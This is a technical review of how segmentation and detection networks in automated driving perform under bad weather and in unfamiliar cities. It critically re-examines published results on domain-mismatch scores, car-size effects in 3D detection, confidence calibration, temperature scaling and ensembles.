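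*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets a stricter standard for a related idea, which is to choose the detection threshold according to the weather. It requires a limit on the expected share of missed objects and a report of how many false positives result. A fair test of a novelty score would check whether it finds more of the missed pedestrians than a single lower threshold for all images does, with the same number of false positives.

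## What is different about unfamiliar cities and countries?

Bad weather mostly affects how clearly a street appears in camera images. A change of place also changes what is in the street, and studies of such changes often compare datasets from different cameras. Satellite positioning already identifies which country a car is in, just as a clock shows when it is night. A warning score is therefore useful in a new city only if it also indicates how poorly the network performs there, or which parts of an image it gets wrong.

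### What changes with place

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) says that cities differ mainly in road geometry, traffic rules and how road users interact. It says these differences are why many companies still introduce automated cars one city at a time.

Vehicle sizes also differ between countries. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) collected four years of sales data for *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* and found that the average car was 5.15 metres long in the United States and 4.40 metres long in Germany.

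Outside cities, the ground and plants change. In *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*, Williams, De Martini and colleagues (2024) trained networks on Cityscapes and tested them on British roads. The British images include gravel roads, Scottish lochs and horses, for which Cityscapes has no class. They also show unfamiliar greenery, which the network could not consistently label as vegetation or terrain, the Cityscapes class for grass and similar ground.

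When researchers compare datasets from different countries, the weather, time of day and camera usually change along with the place. The table shows three datasets they often use, with the image sizes from one such comparison.

| Dataset | Place | Weather and light | Image height × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Several cities, mostly German | Clear, day | 512 × 1024, after shrinking |
| KITTI | Karlsruhe and surroundings | Clear, day | 375 × 1242 |
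| BDD100K | United States | Mixed, day and night | 720 × 1280 |

If a network trained on Cityscapes does badly on BDD100K, the cause could be American streets, darkness, rain or the camera. KITTI has German streets in good weather, so the camera is a more likely cause of a poor result there.

Labelling rules can change as well. Wang and colleagues note that the Argoverse dataset labels the Ford F-Series, a large pickup, as a car, while nuScenes labels some of them as trucks. The Waymo dataset puts all vehicles in one class. The correct label for the same picture depends on the dataset, so this is more than a covariate shift. A score computed from the image cannot detect a change in labelling rules, even though it adds errors to the test result.

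### Measuring mismatch with an autoencoder

In *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to predict, without labels, how much accuracy a network loses in a new domain. They trained a segmentation network and a separate autoencoder on the same Cityscapes images, then measured how well the autoencoder reconstructed images from other datasets.

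Their measure of copying quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which puts the reconstruction error on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared reconstruction error, with pixel values from 0 to 255. A higher PSNR means a better copy, and each drop of 10 decibels (dB) means ten times the squared error. The average PSNR was 29.55 dB on the Cityscapes training images, or a typical error of about 8 brightness levels per pixel. On KITTI it was 20.13 dB, or about 25 levels.

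Löhdefink and colleagues compare whole groups of images, because a single odd image doesn't prove that the domain has changed. They make one histogram of the PSNR values of the training images and another for the new images. The domain mismatch (DM) is the earth mover's distance between the two histograms. This is the least work needed to turn one histogram into the other, where work is the share of images moved times how far they move along the PSNR axis.

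If half of the training images have a PSNR of 29 dB and half have 31, while half of the new images have 20 and half have 24, an optimal solution moves one half by 9 dB and the other by 7. The earth mover's distance is then 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 7 = 8 dB, which is also the difference between the two averages, 30 and 22. The two measures differ only when some values have to move up and others down. For example, if all training images have 25 dB and the new ones are split evenly between 20 and 30, the averages are equal but the distance is 5 dB.

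These are the results for the networks trained on Cityscapes. Loss is the drop in mIoU from the training images, in percentage points.

| Tested on | Average PSNR (dB) | DM (dB) | mIoU (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 29.55 | 0 | 81.2 | 0 |
| Cityscapes, validation | 28.24 | 1.31 | 66.7 | 14.5 |
| BDD100K, validation | 21.26 | 8.29 | 26.7 | 54.5 |
| BDD100K, training | 21.01 | 8.53 | 23.1 | 58.1 |
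| KITTI | 20.13 | 9.41 | 51.1 | 30.1 |

Every mismatch value is within 0.01 dB of the difference between the average PSNRs. This also held when Löhdefink and colleagues trained on BDD100K instead, so in these tests comparing the histograms gave no more information than comparing the averages.

KITTI has the highest mismatch, but the network loses far less accuracy on it than on BDD100K. The network already loses 14.5 points on Cityscapes validation images, so part of every loss is not caused by changing datasets. Compared with its accuracy on those images, the network loses 15.6 points on KITTI and 40.0 on BDD100K's validation images.

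### What a rank correlation of 0.6 proves

Löhdefink and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.6 between mismatch and loss and call the relation strong. They use Kendall's coefficient, which looks at every pair of datasets and checks whether the one with the higher mismatch also has the higher loss:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Mismatch and loss rank the two datasets in the same order in eight of the ten pairs that five datasets make. The two exceptions are KITTI with each half of BDD100K, so τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. If mismatch and loss were unrelated, τ would still be at least 0.6 in 14 of the 120 possible orders, or about 12% of the time.

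The evidence is weaker still because the training images are the reference for both measures. Their mismatch and loss are zero by definition, so the four pairs that include them always agree. Without those pairs, four agree and two disagree, which gives a coefficient of 0.33. A random ordering of the four remaining datasets would give a coefficient at least that high 38% of the time. The two halves of BDD100K also come from the same source, so the test contains only one real comparison between foreign datasets, BDD100K with KITTI, and the mismatch ranks them in the wrong order.

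With training on BDD100K, the coefficient is 0.8 because only one pair, Cityscapes and KITTI, is ordered differently by mismatch and by loss. KITTI has about five times the mismatch of the Cityscapes validation images (3.77 dB against 0.74 dB) but a slightly smaller loss (9.7 points against 9.9).

Together, the two experiments support a coarse link between the autoencoder's mismatch and the loss in performance. Moving from Cityscapes to BDD100K gives a mismatch above 8 dB and a loss of more than 50 points, while the reverse move gives a mismatch below 1 dB and a loss of 8 to 10 points.

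### The proposed threshold

Löhdefink and colleagues propose an operating threshold of twice the mismatch measured on validation images from the training domain. They expect mismatch and loss to rank datasets in the same order below this threshold, and say the shift is always critical above it.

For Cityscapes the threshold is 2 × 1.31 = 2.62 dB, which flags both BDD100K and KITTI. Only the two halves of Cityscapes remain below it, and one of them is the reference, so the agreement in order is not evidence there. For BDD100K the threshold is 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 dB, which flags KITTI but not Cityscapes, although the network scores 44.1% on KITTI and 43.9% on the Cityscapes validation images. A manufacturer using the BDD100K threshold would stop the car in one German city but let it drive in others where its perception was equally poor.

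Image size may explain why KITTI appears so different from Cityscapes. Löhdefink and colleagues shrank the Cityscapes images, which averages out noise and fine texture. An autoencoder trained on these smoother images may reproduce sharper or noisier ones poorly, whatever their content. The segmentation network may be less affected because it can often recognise a road without its fine texture. Williams and colleagues' results also suggest that KITTI is close to Cityscapes. After training with labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled images from the test domain, their networks labelled 82% of pixels correctly on KITTI, compared with 70% in London and 68% on BDD100K.

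Bär, Klingner and colleagues (2022), from the same research group, later tested whether reconstruction could predict the accuracy of single images in *Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation by a Self-Supervised Image Reconstruction Decoder*. They reconstructed each image from the segmentation network's own features instead of using a separate autoencoder. When they added noise and adversarial attacks of many strengths, the correlation between PSNR and mIoU reached 0.85 on Cityscapes and 0.75 on KITTI. On undistorted images, it was between −0.01 and 0.24 on Cityscapes and between −0.29 and −0.43 on KITTI, depending on the design. The negative correlation on KITTI, which was recorded in Karlsruhe, means that the network tended to segment undistorted images less accurately when it reconstructed them better.

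Bär and colleagues conclude that the correlations are high only because stronger distortion lowers both measures. At any one strength of distortion, the correlation was low. A follow-up paper, *Improvements to Image Reconstruction-Based Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation* (Bär, Kusuma and Fingscheidt, 2023), adds that the design with the highest correlation doesn't always predict accuracy best.

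They also compared German cities in the same dataset. The network scored 65.0% on images from Lindau and 73.0% on images from Frankfurt and Münster. All three designs they compared copied the Lindau images slightly better, so Lindau looked less foreign despite its lower accuracy. There are only 59 Lindau images, so a few rare objects could account for much of the gap.

### Car size and 3D detection

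Small differences in appearance can also cause large errors. Wang and colleagues studied detectors that draw a three-dimensional box around each car using data from LiDAR, a laser scanner that records the street as a cloud of points. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box, here calculated from volumes, is at least 0.7.

A detector trained on KITTI had an average precision of 82.5% on nearby, clearly visible cars in KITTI, but 11.9% on such cars in the Waymo dataset from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. A detector trained on the Waymo data reached 85.3% on the Waymo cars.

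The KITTI detector had found most of the American cars but drawn boxes of the wrong size. The average car box in KITTI is 3.89 metres long, 1.62 wide and 1.53 high, a volume of 9.6 cubic metres. The Waymo average is 4.80 by 2.11 by 1.79 metres, or 18.1 cubic metres. If the detector puts a box of average German size entirely inside the true box of an average American car, the intersection over union is 9.6/18.1, or 0.53, so the detection counts as an error even though the detector has found the car. Part of the size difference may come from the labels, since Waymo's single vehicle class also includes trucks.

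Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each detected car its true size while leaving the position and direction of the box unchanged. They also tried two practical remedies. In one, they resized the cars in the KITTI training data to match the average size in the new place, then trained the detector further. In the other, they trained it further on ten labelled scenes from the new place. The table gives average precision in percent for nearby, clearly visible cars.

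| Detector | Argoverse | nuScenes | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on KITTI | 27.7 | 13.3 | 11.9 |
| With true box sizes | 65.7 | 33.5 | 77.1 |
| With resized training cars | 48.2 | 23.9 | 53.3 |
| With ten local scenes | 49.2 | 21.7 | 70.9 |
| Trained on the local dataset | 57.8 | 38.1 | 85.3 |

Using the true car sizes recovers most of the loss in every case. On Argoverse it gives a better result than local training, because a locally trained detector also gets some sizes wrong. Resizing the training cars requires only average dimensions, and sales figures worked almost as well as measurements from the datasets. Adding the average size difference to each predicted box was much less reliable, and on Argoverse it lowered the result from 27.7% to 9.0%. The detector had already made its boxes somewhat larger for the larger cars, so adding the full difference made them too large.

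Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify the dataset from the laser points on a single car, and it was almost perfect. Box dimensions alone reliably identified KITTI but separated the other datasets less well. They conclude that the style of the points, such as their density, is more useful for telling datasets apart, but that car size is the main cause of the detector's errors. A novelty score might therefore respond mostly to the scanner. If a manufacturer fitted the German scanner to a car in Phoenix, the score could fall sharply while the detector's boxes remained too small.

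The errors look less serious when Wang and colleagues lower the required overlap to 0.4 or less. Detectors trained elsewhere then do about as well on KITTI as the one trained there. But to avoid a collision, a driving system has to detect where another car ends as well as that it is present. These detectors don't use cameras, but Wang and colleagues expect the same problem with stereo cameras, which also capture a car from only one side, so its length has to be estimated from previous examples.

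### Learning uncertainty from unlabelled local images

Wang and colleagues improved their detectors with ten labelled local scenes, but labelling every pixel for segmentation is expensive. Williams and colleagues instead use unlabelled images from the new place to teach a segmentation network where it is likely to be wrong.

Their network represents each class by a prototype, which is the average feature vector of that class in the labelled training images, scaled to length 1. It compares each pixel's feature vector with every prototype by cosine similarity. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold γ, the network assigns the pixel to that class. Otherwise, it marks the pixel as uncertain. With γ at 0.6, a pixel with similarities of 0.8 to road and 0.5 to pavement is classified as road, while a pixel with 0.5 to vegetation and 0.45 to terrain is marked as uncertain. The highest similarity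 is an uncertainty score because it depends on how well the network's preferred class fits the pixel.

The training repeats these steps:

1. Make two versions of an unlabelled local image, with different colours and with one version zoomed in on part of the scene.
2. Segment both and record which pixels get the same class in each.
3. Set γ so that the share of certain pixels equals the share of matching ones. If 70% match, the 70% with the highest similarity count as certain.
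4. Adjust the network so that the certain pixels match better, without forcing the uncertain ones to match.

The method uses agreement between the network's predictions for two versions of an image in place of the missing labels. If changing the colours changes a prediction from grass to pavement, that prediction is probably unreliable. But the network can also give both versions the same wrong label, and it can reach perfect agreement by labelling everything as road. Some variants that Williams and colleagues tried did almost exactly that. They prevent it by keeping the features spread out and using different final layers for the two versions.

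### The SAX benchmark

To test the method, Williams and colleagues labelled more than 700 images from the Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX) driving project, taken in London, the New Forest (a rural part of southern England) and the Scottish Highlands. An ordinary network trained on Cityscapes labelled 57.1% of pixels correctly in London, 53.8% in the New Forest and 39.4% in the Scottish Highlands. The vehicle and cameras were similar in all three areas, so more of this decline is due to scenery than it would be in a comparison between unrelated datasets.

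The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong pixels from correct ones, with labelled training images from Cityscapes.

| Score | London | New Forest | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.723 | 0.686 | 0.674 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.725 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 0.630 | 0.645 | 0.629 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.620 | 0.605 | 0.607 |
| New method, Cityscapes images only | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.669 |
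| New method, local unlabelled images | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 |
| New method, London images first, then local | – | 0.880 | 0.859 |

This is a much better test of a warning than asking whether an image comes from Scotland. Within each column, the wrong and correct pixels come from the same area, so a score that reflected only the area or the camera would get 0.5. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures unfamiliarity, does only moderately better.

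Most of the gain comes from the local images. When Williams and colleagues replaced the unlabelled local images with Cityscapes images and kept the training steps the same, the AUROC was about 0.1 lower in all three areas. Scotland was so unlike Cityscapes that training on Scottish images alone helped much less than training on London images first and then Scottish ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that London works as an intermediate step because it is more like Cityscapes.

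A network can have a good AUROC and still mislabel much of the street. In Scotland, at the threshold that sorts the most pixels correctly, the best version of the network labelled 43% of pixels correctly and marked them as certain. It mislabelled another 35% but marked them as uncertain. The remaining 22% were sorted wrongly, meaning they were either mislabelled and marked as certain or labelled correctly and marked as uncertain. In London, 62.5% were labelled correctly and marked as certain, and 17% were sorted wrongly.

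More varied labelled data can partly replace local images. BDD100K has more than twice as many labelled training images as Cityscapes and much more variety. When Williams and colleagues trained on BDD100K instead of Cityscapes, the AUROC in Scotland rose from 0.674 to 0.810 for plain confidence and from 0.629 to 0.862 for the ensemble of five. The ensemble used no Scottish images but still did slightly better than the best version of their own method, which scored 0.855. However, the ensemble has to run five networks, while their method takes no longer than ordinary segmentation.

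### Collecting images in advance

The method requires someone to drive in the new area and retrain the network before customers use the car there. Williams and colleagues consider this easy because it takes only a vehicle and a place to drive, and nobody has to sort or label the images. This suits a robotaxi company preparing to open in a new city, but it is less practical for a private car whose owner may cross several borders on holiday.

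Training with unlabelled images helps somewhat even in places the images didn't cover. WildDash is a test set of images from around the world, in many kinds of weather and light. A network trained with unlabelled images from London and Scotland reached an AUROC of 0.852 on WildDash, compared with 0.803 for the best of the older methods. This was still below the best result of Williams and colleagues' networks in each of the three areas they had trained for.

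A threshold chosen in one area may also work in another. For a network trained on London images, using London's best threshold in Scotland instead of Scotland's own best lowered a combined measure of precision and recall by less than 0.2%. However, this was an easy test because the cameras were similar, and a new camera could shift all the similarity scores at once.

Local images also improve predictions of accuracy. Bär and colleagues used reconstruction quality, measured as PSNR, to estimate mIoU on KITTI images, including distorted ones. Their estimates were off by an average of 11.6 percentage points when they fitted the conversion from PSNR to mIoU on Cityscapes, and by 8.0 points when they fitted it on 50 labelled KITTI images. *Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) instead uses estimates of the distance to objects, and needs a LiDAR. Bär and colleagues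 report that its average error on KITTI was 7.8 points after training with Cityscapes video and 6.0 with unlabelled KITTI video.

### Tests between cities in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies often test driving software as a whole, from the camera image to the planned path. Many use the nuScenes dataset, which covers Boston and Singapore, so researchers can change the city without changing the dataset. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained the SparseDrive planner only on Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore. Adaptation means the software adjusts itself during the test, without labels. Path error is the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took.

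| Place | Path error (m) | After adaptation | Collision rate (%) | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 | – | 0.01 | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 1.25 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The planner did worse in every Singapore district. Path error was almost the same in One-North and Queenstown, but the collision rate was more than four times as high in One-North. A score based only on whether a scene was in Singapore would be the same for both districts.

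These figures reflect planning as well as perception. Traffic in Singapore drives on the left, so a system trained in Boston could perceive the street correctly and still plan a path on the wrong side. The absolute numbers also depend on the test procedure. *RoCA* (2025) reports a path error of only 0.544 metres for SparseDrive on the same move from Boston to Singapore.

The Singapore scenes might also be harder than the Boston ones. *CityGen* (2026) proposes a test that controls for this, covering object detection, segmentation and planning. One set of models is trained only on Singapore and another on both cities, and all are tested on Boston. Since the test images are the same, any difference in performance comes from the training data. But the models trained on both cities also get more training images, so a fair comparison would have to keep the number equal.

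Road layout can cause failures even without a change of country. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) used the CARLA simulator to train driving programs in one virtual town and test them in four others. Three of the programs completed an average of 14.3%, 6.8% and 5.8% of their tasks in the unfamiliar towns. A motorway layout and a town with roads on several levels were the hardest. Because these programs learn by trial and error in a single town, their results probably exaggerate the problem for systems with more varied training.

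Companies report much better transfer. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, says in *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) that one model drove in 90 cities in 90 days without retraining. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor, now puts the total at more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan, without fine-tuning for each city. It says the training data come from over 70 countries.

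A city can be new in this sense even if the model has trained on images from it. A Wayve slide deck by Fabris lists Varese in Italy and Minato in Japan as having no training data, but Seattle and Vancouver as having a limited amount from partners. Wayve also collected local data before its American tests. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, 500 hours of US driving over eight weeks brought performance close to the British level, while UKTN's *Wayve's AI driving model successfully adapts to US behaviours* (2025) describes US and British performance as equivalent.

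Wayve's results fit Williams and colleagues' finding that varied training data make a new place less of a problem. But a list of cities shows only where the car has driven. Wayve would have to compare a warning score with the perception errors in each city to find out whether the score works there.

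## Does a segmentation model's own uncertainty find its errors?

A segmentation network produces a confidence for every pixel along with its label, so a warning based on confidence needs no second network. For this to work in bad weather or abroad, confidence has to drop when accuracy drops, and most of all at the pixels the network mislabels. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. Ranking metrics such as AUROC measure whether mislabeled pixels have lower confidence than correct ones. Many networks do well on one and badly on the other.

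### Calibration on Indian roads and in bad weather

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) tests whether newer networks are more trustworthy by comparing two generations trained on Cityscapes. The older networks use ResNet, a convolutional encoder that was standard for years. The newer ones are three families of transformers (SETR, Segmenter and SegFormer) and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design changes inspired by transformers. The test images came from Cityscapes, the Indian Driving Dataset (Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts) and ACDC. Objects outside the 19 Cityscapes classes did not count, so the main tests concern covariate shift.

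They measured segmentation error as 100 minus mIoU and divided it by the error of the best network on Cityscapes. From Cityscapes to ACDC, this relative error roughly doubled for the newer networks and tripled for the older ones. ECE, divided by its lowest value on Cityscapes, grew about 40 times for all of them. The newer networks are therefore much more accurate in bad weather but not much better calibrated.

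The factor of 40 sounds worse than it is, because the divisor is tiny. An appendix gives absolute values for four networks, in percent:

| Network | mIoU: Cityscapes | India | ACDC | ECE: Cityscapes | India | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 81.6 | 65.7 | 60.6 | 0.81 | 5.27 | 20.07 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9 | 62.5 | 59.4 | 1.93 | 6.46 | 21.37 |
| Segmenter | 76.2 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 0.83 | 4.14 | 18.59 |
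| ResNet-50 (BiT version) | 76.5 | 57.2 | 46.7 | 0.65 | 5.20 | 19.63 |

Each network's expected calibration error (ECE) grows to between 11 and 30 times its value on Cityscapes. The absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, about 20 points, matters more for a car. For example, a network could have an average confidence of 95% but label only 75% of pixels correctly.

Segmenter is slightly more accurate on ACDC than on the Indian images, yet its ECE is more than four times as high. One possible reason is that ECE averages over pixels, while mIoU averages over classes. Sky fills a large part of many images, and in ACDC's original test, networks trained on Cityscapes labelled almost no night sky correctly. A network that confidently labels night sky as building raises its ECE a lot but loses the score for only one of 19 classes. Some of the 20 points may therefore come from errors that hardly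 matter for driving, and some may come from regions that ACDC's annotators could identify only with the help of a clear image. The study reports ACDC as a whole, so it doesn't show how much each condition contributes.

Mask2Former predicts a set of object outlines and a class for each, instead of classifying every pixel separately. It had the highest mIoU in the study on all three datasets. It was poorly calibrated on Cityscapes, but its ECE rose less steeply than the other networks' did as the shift grew.

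### The prediction rejection ratio

Even a confidence that is 20 points too high everywhere can be a good warning if it is lowest where the network is wrong. To test this, de Jorge and colleagues used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). The calculation discards predictions one by one, starting with the least confident, and records the accuracy of those that remain. The average of these accuracies, A, is then compared with two reference values:

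PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

A_random is the result of discarding predictions in random order, and A_perfect is the result of discarding all the wrong ones first. A PRR of 100% means perfect sorting, 0% means no better than chance, and a negative value means the network tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

Suppose a network makes five predictions and one is wrong. Discarding predictions at random keeps the expected accuracy at 80%. Perfect discarding removes the wrong prediction first, so the accuracy is 80% before anything is discarded and 100% at each of the four later steps, an average of 96%. If the wrong prediction has the second-lowest confidence, the accuracies are 80%, 75%, 100%, 100% and 100%, an average of 91%. The PRR is then (91 − 80) / (96 − 80), or 69%. If the wrong prediction has the third-lowest confidence, the PRR drops to 27%.

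Without the two reference values, an accurate network would have a high average simply because it makes few errors. PRR removes most of this advantage, which makes comparisons between networks fairer.

On Cityscapes, the old ResNet networks had a higher PRR than the newer networks, but on ACDC the newer networks had both the higher PRR and the higher mIoU. Mask2Former was again an exception, with a much better PRR than the others on Cityscapes and a much worse one on ACDC. A manufacturer who chose a network by how well its confidence sorts errors in clear weather could therefore get a poor one for snow or darkness.

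### Why accurate networks are worse at detecting a shift

De Jorge and colleagues also tested whether confidence can separate normal images from shifted ones. They averaged the confidence over each image and calculated the AUROC for telling Cityscapes images from Indian and ACDC images. They found that the more accurate networks did worse and that ResNet-18, a small, old encoder, did best, which they describe as a trade-off between robustness and uncertainty.

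Whether a low AUROC for detecting rainy images is a fault depends on what the uncertainty score is for. Suppose two networks have perfectly calibrated confidence. One labels 95% of pixels correctly in both sunshine and rain, and the other labels 95% correctly in sunshine but 75% in rain. The weaker network's average confidence drops by 20 points in rain, so it easily separates rainy images from sunny ones. The better network's average confidence stays the same because it is just as accurate in rain, so its AUROC is about 0.5, no better than chance.

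The ECE values suggest that something like this happened on ACDC, where ConvNeXt-B and the ResNet-50 have almost the same ECE, 20.1% and 19.6%. If both are overconfident at nearly every level of confidence, each has an average confidence about 20 points above its accuracy. The ResNet's average confidence is then lower than ConvNeXt's by about as much as its accuracy is. On this reading, the older ResNet detects the shift better because it makes more errors, not because it is better calibrated.

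The AUROCs ranged from roughly 0.4 to 1.0, and a value below 0.5 means that the shifted images usually had higher average confidence. Every network was less accurate on those images, so confidence that stays level or rises on them is still a fault. A separate novelty score is better for warning that conditions differ from those tested. For finding errors, the PRR on the shifted images is the measure to use instead of this AUROC.

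### Temperature scaling

The standard remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant T before softmax. The pixel with logits of 5.00, 3.75 and 3.05 has probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. With T = 2, these become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Temperature scaling changes the confidence but never the predicted label. Developers choose the T that maximizes the probability of the correct labels in a held-out set, which takes a few minutes and no retraining.

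De Jorge and colleagues set T on Cityscapes images that the networks had not trained on. This improved calibration overall, most of all for SegFormer, but the ECE on Indian and ACDC images stayed far above the ECE on Cityscapes. An example with two classes shows why no single temperature suits both Cityscapes and ACDC. If the logits differ by 2.94, the confidence is 95% at T = 1. Suppose 95% of such pixels are correct on Cityscapes but only 75% on ACDC. T should then be 1 for Cityscapes and about 2.7 for ACDC. But with T = 2.7, the confidence on Cityscapes would also be 75%, which is 20 points too low.

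They therefore tried choosing the temperature to fit the image. One method sorts the held-out images into 16 groups by their features, gives each group its own temperature, and then gives a new image the temperature of the most similar group. This helped little when the groups came only from Cityscapes, because a night image was still matched to a group of daylight images. When the groups included images from all three datasets, the method did about as well as temperatures fitted on the test domain itself. So it works when developers have already collected labelled images of the conditions the car will meet.

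The experiments with groups also exposed a weakness of ECE, which can be low on a test set of mixed weather even when the network is overconfident at night. Suppose a network has a confidence of 80% on all pixels but is right on 90% of clear-weather pixels and 70% of night pixels. On an equal mix of the two, it is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero, although its confidence is off by 10 points in both conditions. De Jorge and colleagues also prove that lowering the ECE within each group does not necessarily lower it for the groups combined.

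### A temperature for every pixel

Local temperature scaling trains a small extra network that uses the image and the logits to give each pixel its own temperature. Its developers designed it for familiar images, but de Jorge and colleagues found it the best of the three methods under shift, even when they trained it only on Cityscapes. For some segmentation networks, it gave a lower ECE on ACDC than a single temperature fitted on ACDC images. On Cityscapes, the single temperature was better.

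Local temperatures can also change which pixels have the lowest confidence, while a single temperature hardly affects this. PRR rose sharply on ACDC, so the method made confidence better at identifying errors as well as more accurate as a percentage. PRR did not improve significantly on the other datasets. On Indian images, the extra network gave high temperatures to auto-rickshaws, billboards and other things that have no Cityscapes class.

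The extra network did better with only the image than with only the logits on ACDC, and worse on Cityscapes, though this varied between segmentation networks. This makes sense if the logits look normal in a dark region that the segmentation network misclassifies, while the image shows that the region is dark. In that case, local temperature scaling is partly a novelty score, with the advantage that it applies to each pixel and acts on the segmentation network's own prediction.

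Other researchers have looked for images to calibrate on. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation: Can We Use Synthetic Data?* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) uses artificial images of shifted conditions and reports that calibrating on them improves confidence estimates under real shifts. *DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses unlabelled images from the new domain. It reports that temperatures fitted on the training domain often don't transfer, and that methods which adapt a network to a new domain raise its accuracy without fixing its calibration.

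DA-Cal calibrates a network using the labels that the network generates for its own training. A hard label keeps only the top class, while a soft label keeps all the probabilities, such as 70% road, 20% car and 10% person. Li and colleagues argue that if the network were perfectly calibrated, both kinds would train it equally well on average. In their experiments soft labels did much worse, which they attribute to poor calibration. DA-Cal therefore adjusts a temperature for each pixel until soft labels work well in training. The paper reports clearly better calibration and somewhat better segmentation.

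Their argument has a gap, because soft labels could do worse than hard labels even with perfect calibration. Soft labels are equivalent to true labels drawn with the predicted probabilities, whereas a hard label is always the most probable class. DA-Cal also evaluates its temperatures partly against the network's own hard labels, so it can fail to correct a mistake that the network makes consistently in the new domain.

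### Averaging several networks

An ensemble improves calibration because, when its members confidently choose different classes, their averaged confidence is lower than that of any single member. In *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift* (Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2021), a network trained on Cityscapes had an ECE of 1.49% there and 9.55% on BDD100K. Randomly changing the colours of the training images reduced the ECE on BDD100K to 5.07%. An ensemble of five networks, with different encoders and different changes to the training images, reached 1.09%, compared with an average of 4.56% for its members. Its mIoU was also higher, at 56.2% against 49.3%.

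Averaging can also make calibration worse, however. When Cygert and colleagues trained the same kind of ensemble on images from a video game and tested it on other images from the same game, the ECE rose from 0.21% for the single networks to 1.02% for the ensemble. The single networks were already well calibrated on these images, so lowering their confidence by averaging probably made the ensemble underconfident.

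More recent tests are less favourable. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) finds that on Cityscapes images with artificial distortions, such as changed brightness, ensembles improve the segmentation but do not reliably correct the calibration. It also warns that some correction methods can change the labels. Under strong distortion, one such method changed 11.1% of the labels and had a Dice score (an overlap measure similar to intersection over union) of 57.7. A method that kept the ensemble's labels scored 68.2 and also improved most measures of calibration.

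### Lowering the sun in a simulator

ACDC and the Indian images each differ from Cityscapes by one large change in conditions. Postels and colleagues changed conditions gradually by recording drives in the CARLA simulator. They trained segmentation networks on scenes with the sun directly overhead, then lowered the sun to 5 degrees below the horizon, using steps of 1 degree near the end, where the light changes fastest. They also increased rain in four steps.

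For each score, they calculated the AUROC for separating wrong pixels from correct ones, pooling all levels of light and rain. They also introduced a measure based on the lift curve, which plots the accuracy of the most certain share of predictions divided by the accuracy of a random selection. The measure averages this ratio over all shares, subtracts 1 so that random sorting scores 0, and divides by the corresponding value for perfect sorting so that the maximum is 1. In the example with five predictions, the average is 91/80 for the score and 96/80 for perfect sorting, so the result is 0.1375/0.2, or 0.69. This equals the PRR, as it always does when both measures use accuracy in this way.

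The table also includes results on Cityscapes images with artificial noise, blur and similar damage. All figures are averages over five training runs.

| Score | AUROC, damaged Cityscapes | AUROC, simulator | Lift measure, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
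| MIR | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.619 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.467 | −0.038 |

DDU and MIR measure uncertainty by the density of a Gaussian mixture fitted to the network's features. To prevent feature collapse, DDU preserves distances and MIR trains the network to rebuild the image. SNGP also preserves distances, but it replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain far from the training data. Its uncertainty therefore comes from the prediction, not from the features alone as in DDU and MIR.

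DDU's AUROC of 0.467 in the simulator is no better than chance. The test mixes noon with dusk, and the networks presumably make more errors at dusk, so even a score that rose only with darkness would exceed 0.5. Postels and colleagues found that these methods do compete well at recognising unfamiliar images. On small photographs with artificial damage, however, DDU again had the lowest AUROC for errors, at 0.673 compared with 0.782 for softmax entropy.

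Softmax entropy did better than Postels and colleagues expected. They thought it would do badly under shift because in theory it captures only aleatoric uncertainty. In the simulator, SNGP is slightly worse than softmax entropy on both measures (0.853 against 0.854, and 0.813 against 0.818), although they write that SNGP consistently beats it. Ensembles, which they call the best method there, have the highest AUROC, but softmax entropy has the highest value on the lift measure. Dropout, which takes several passes, is worse than softmax entropy on both. The extra methods improve AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 on the damaged Cityscapes images, but the simulator experiment gives little reason to use them for a change in light and rain.

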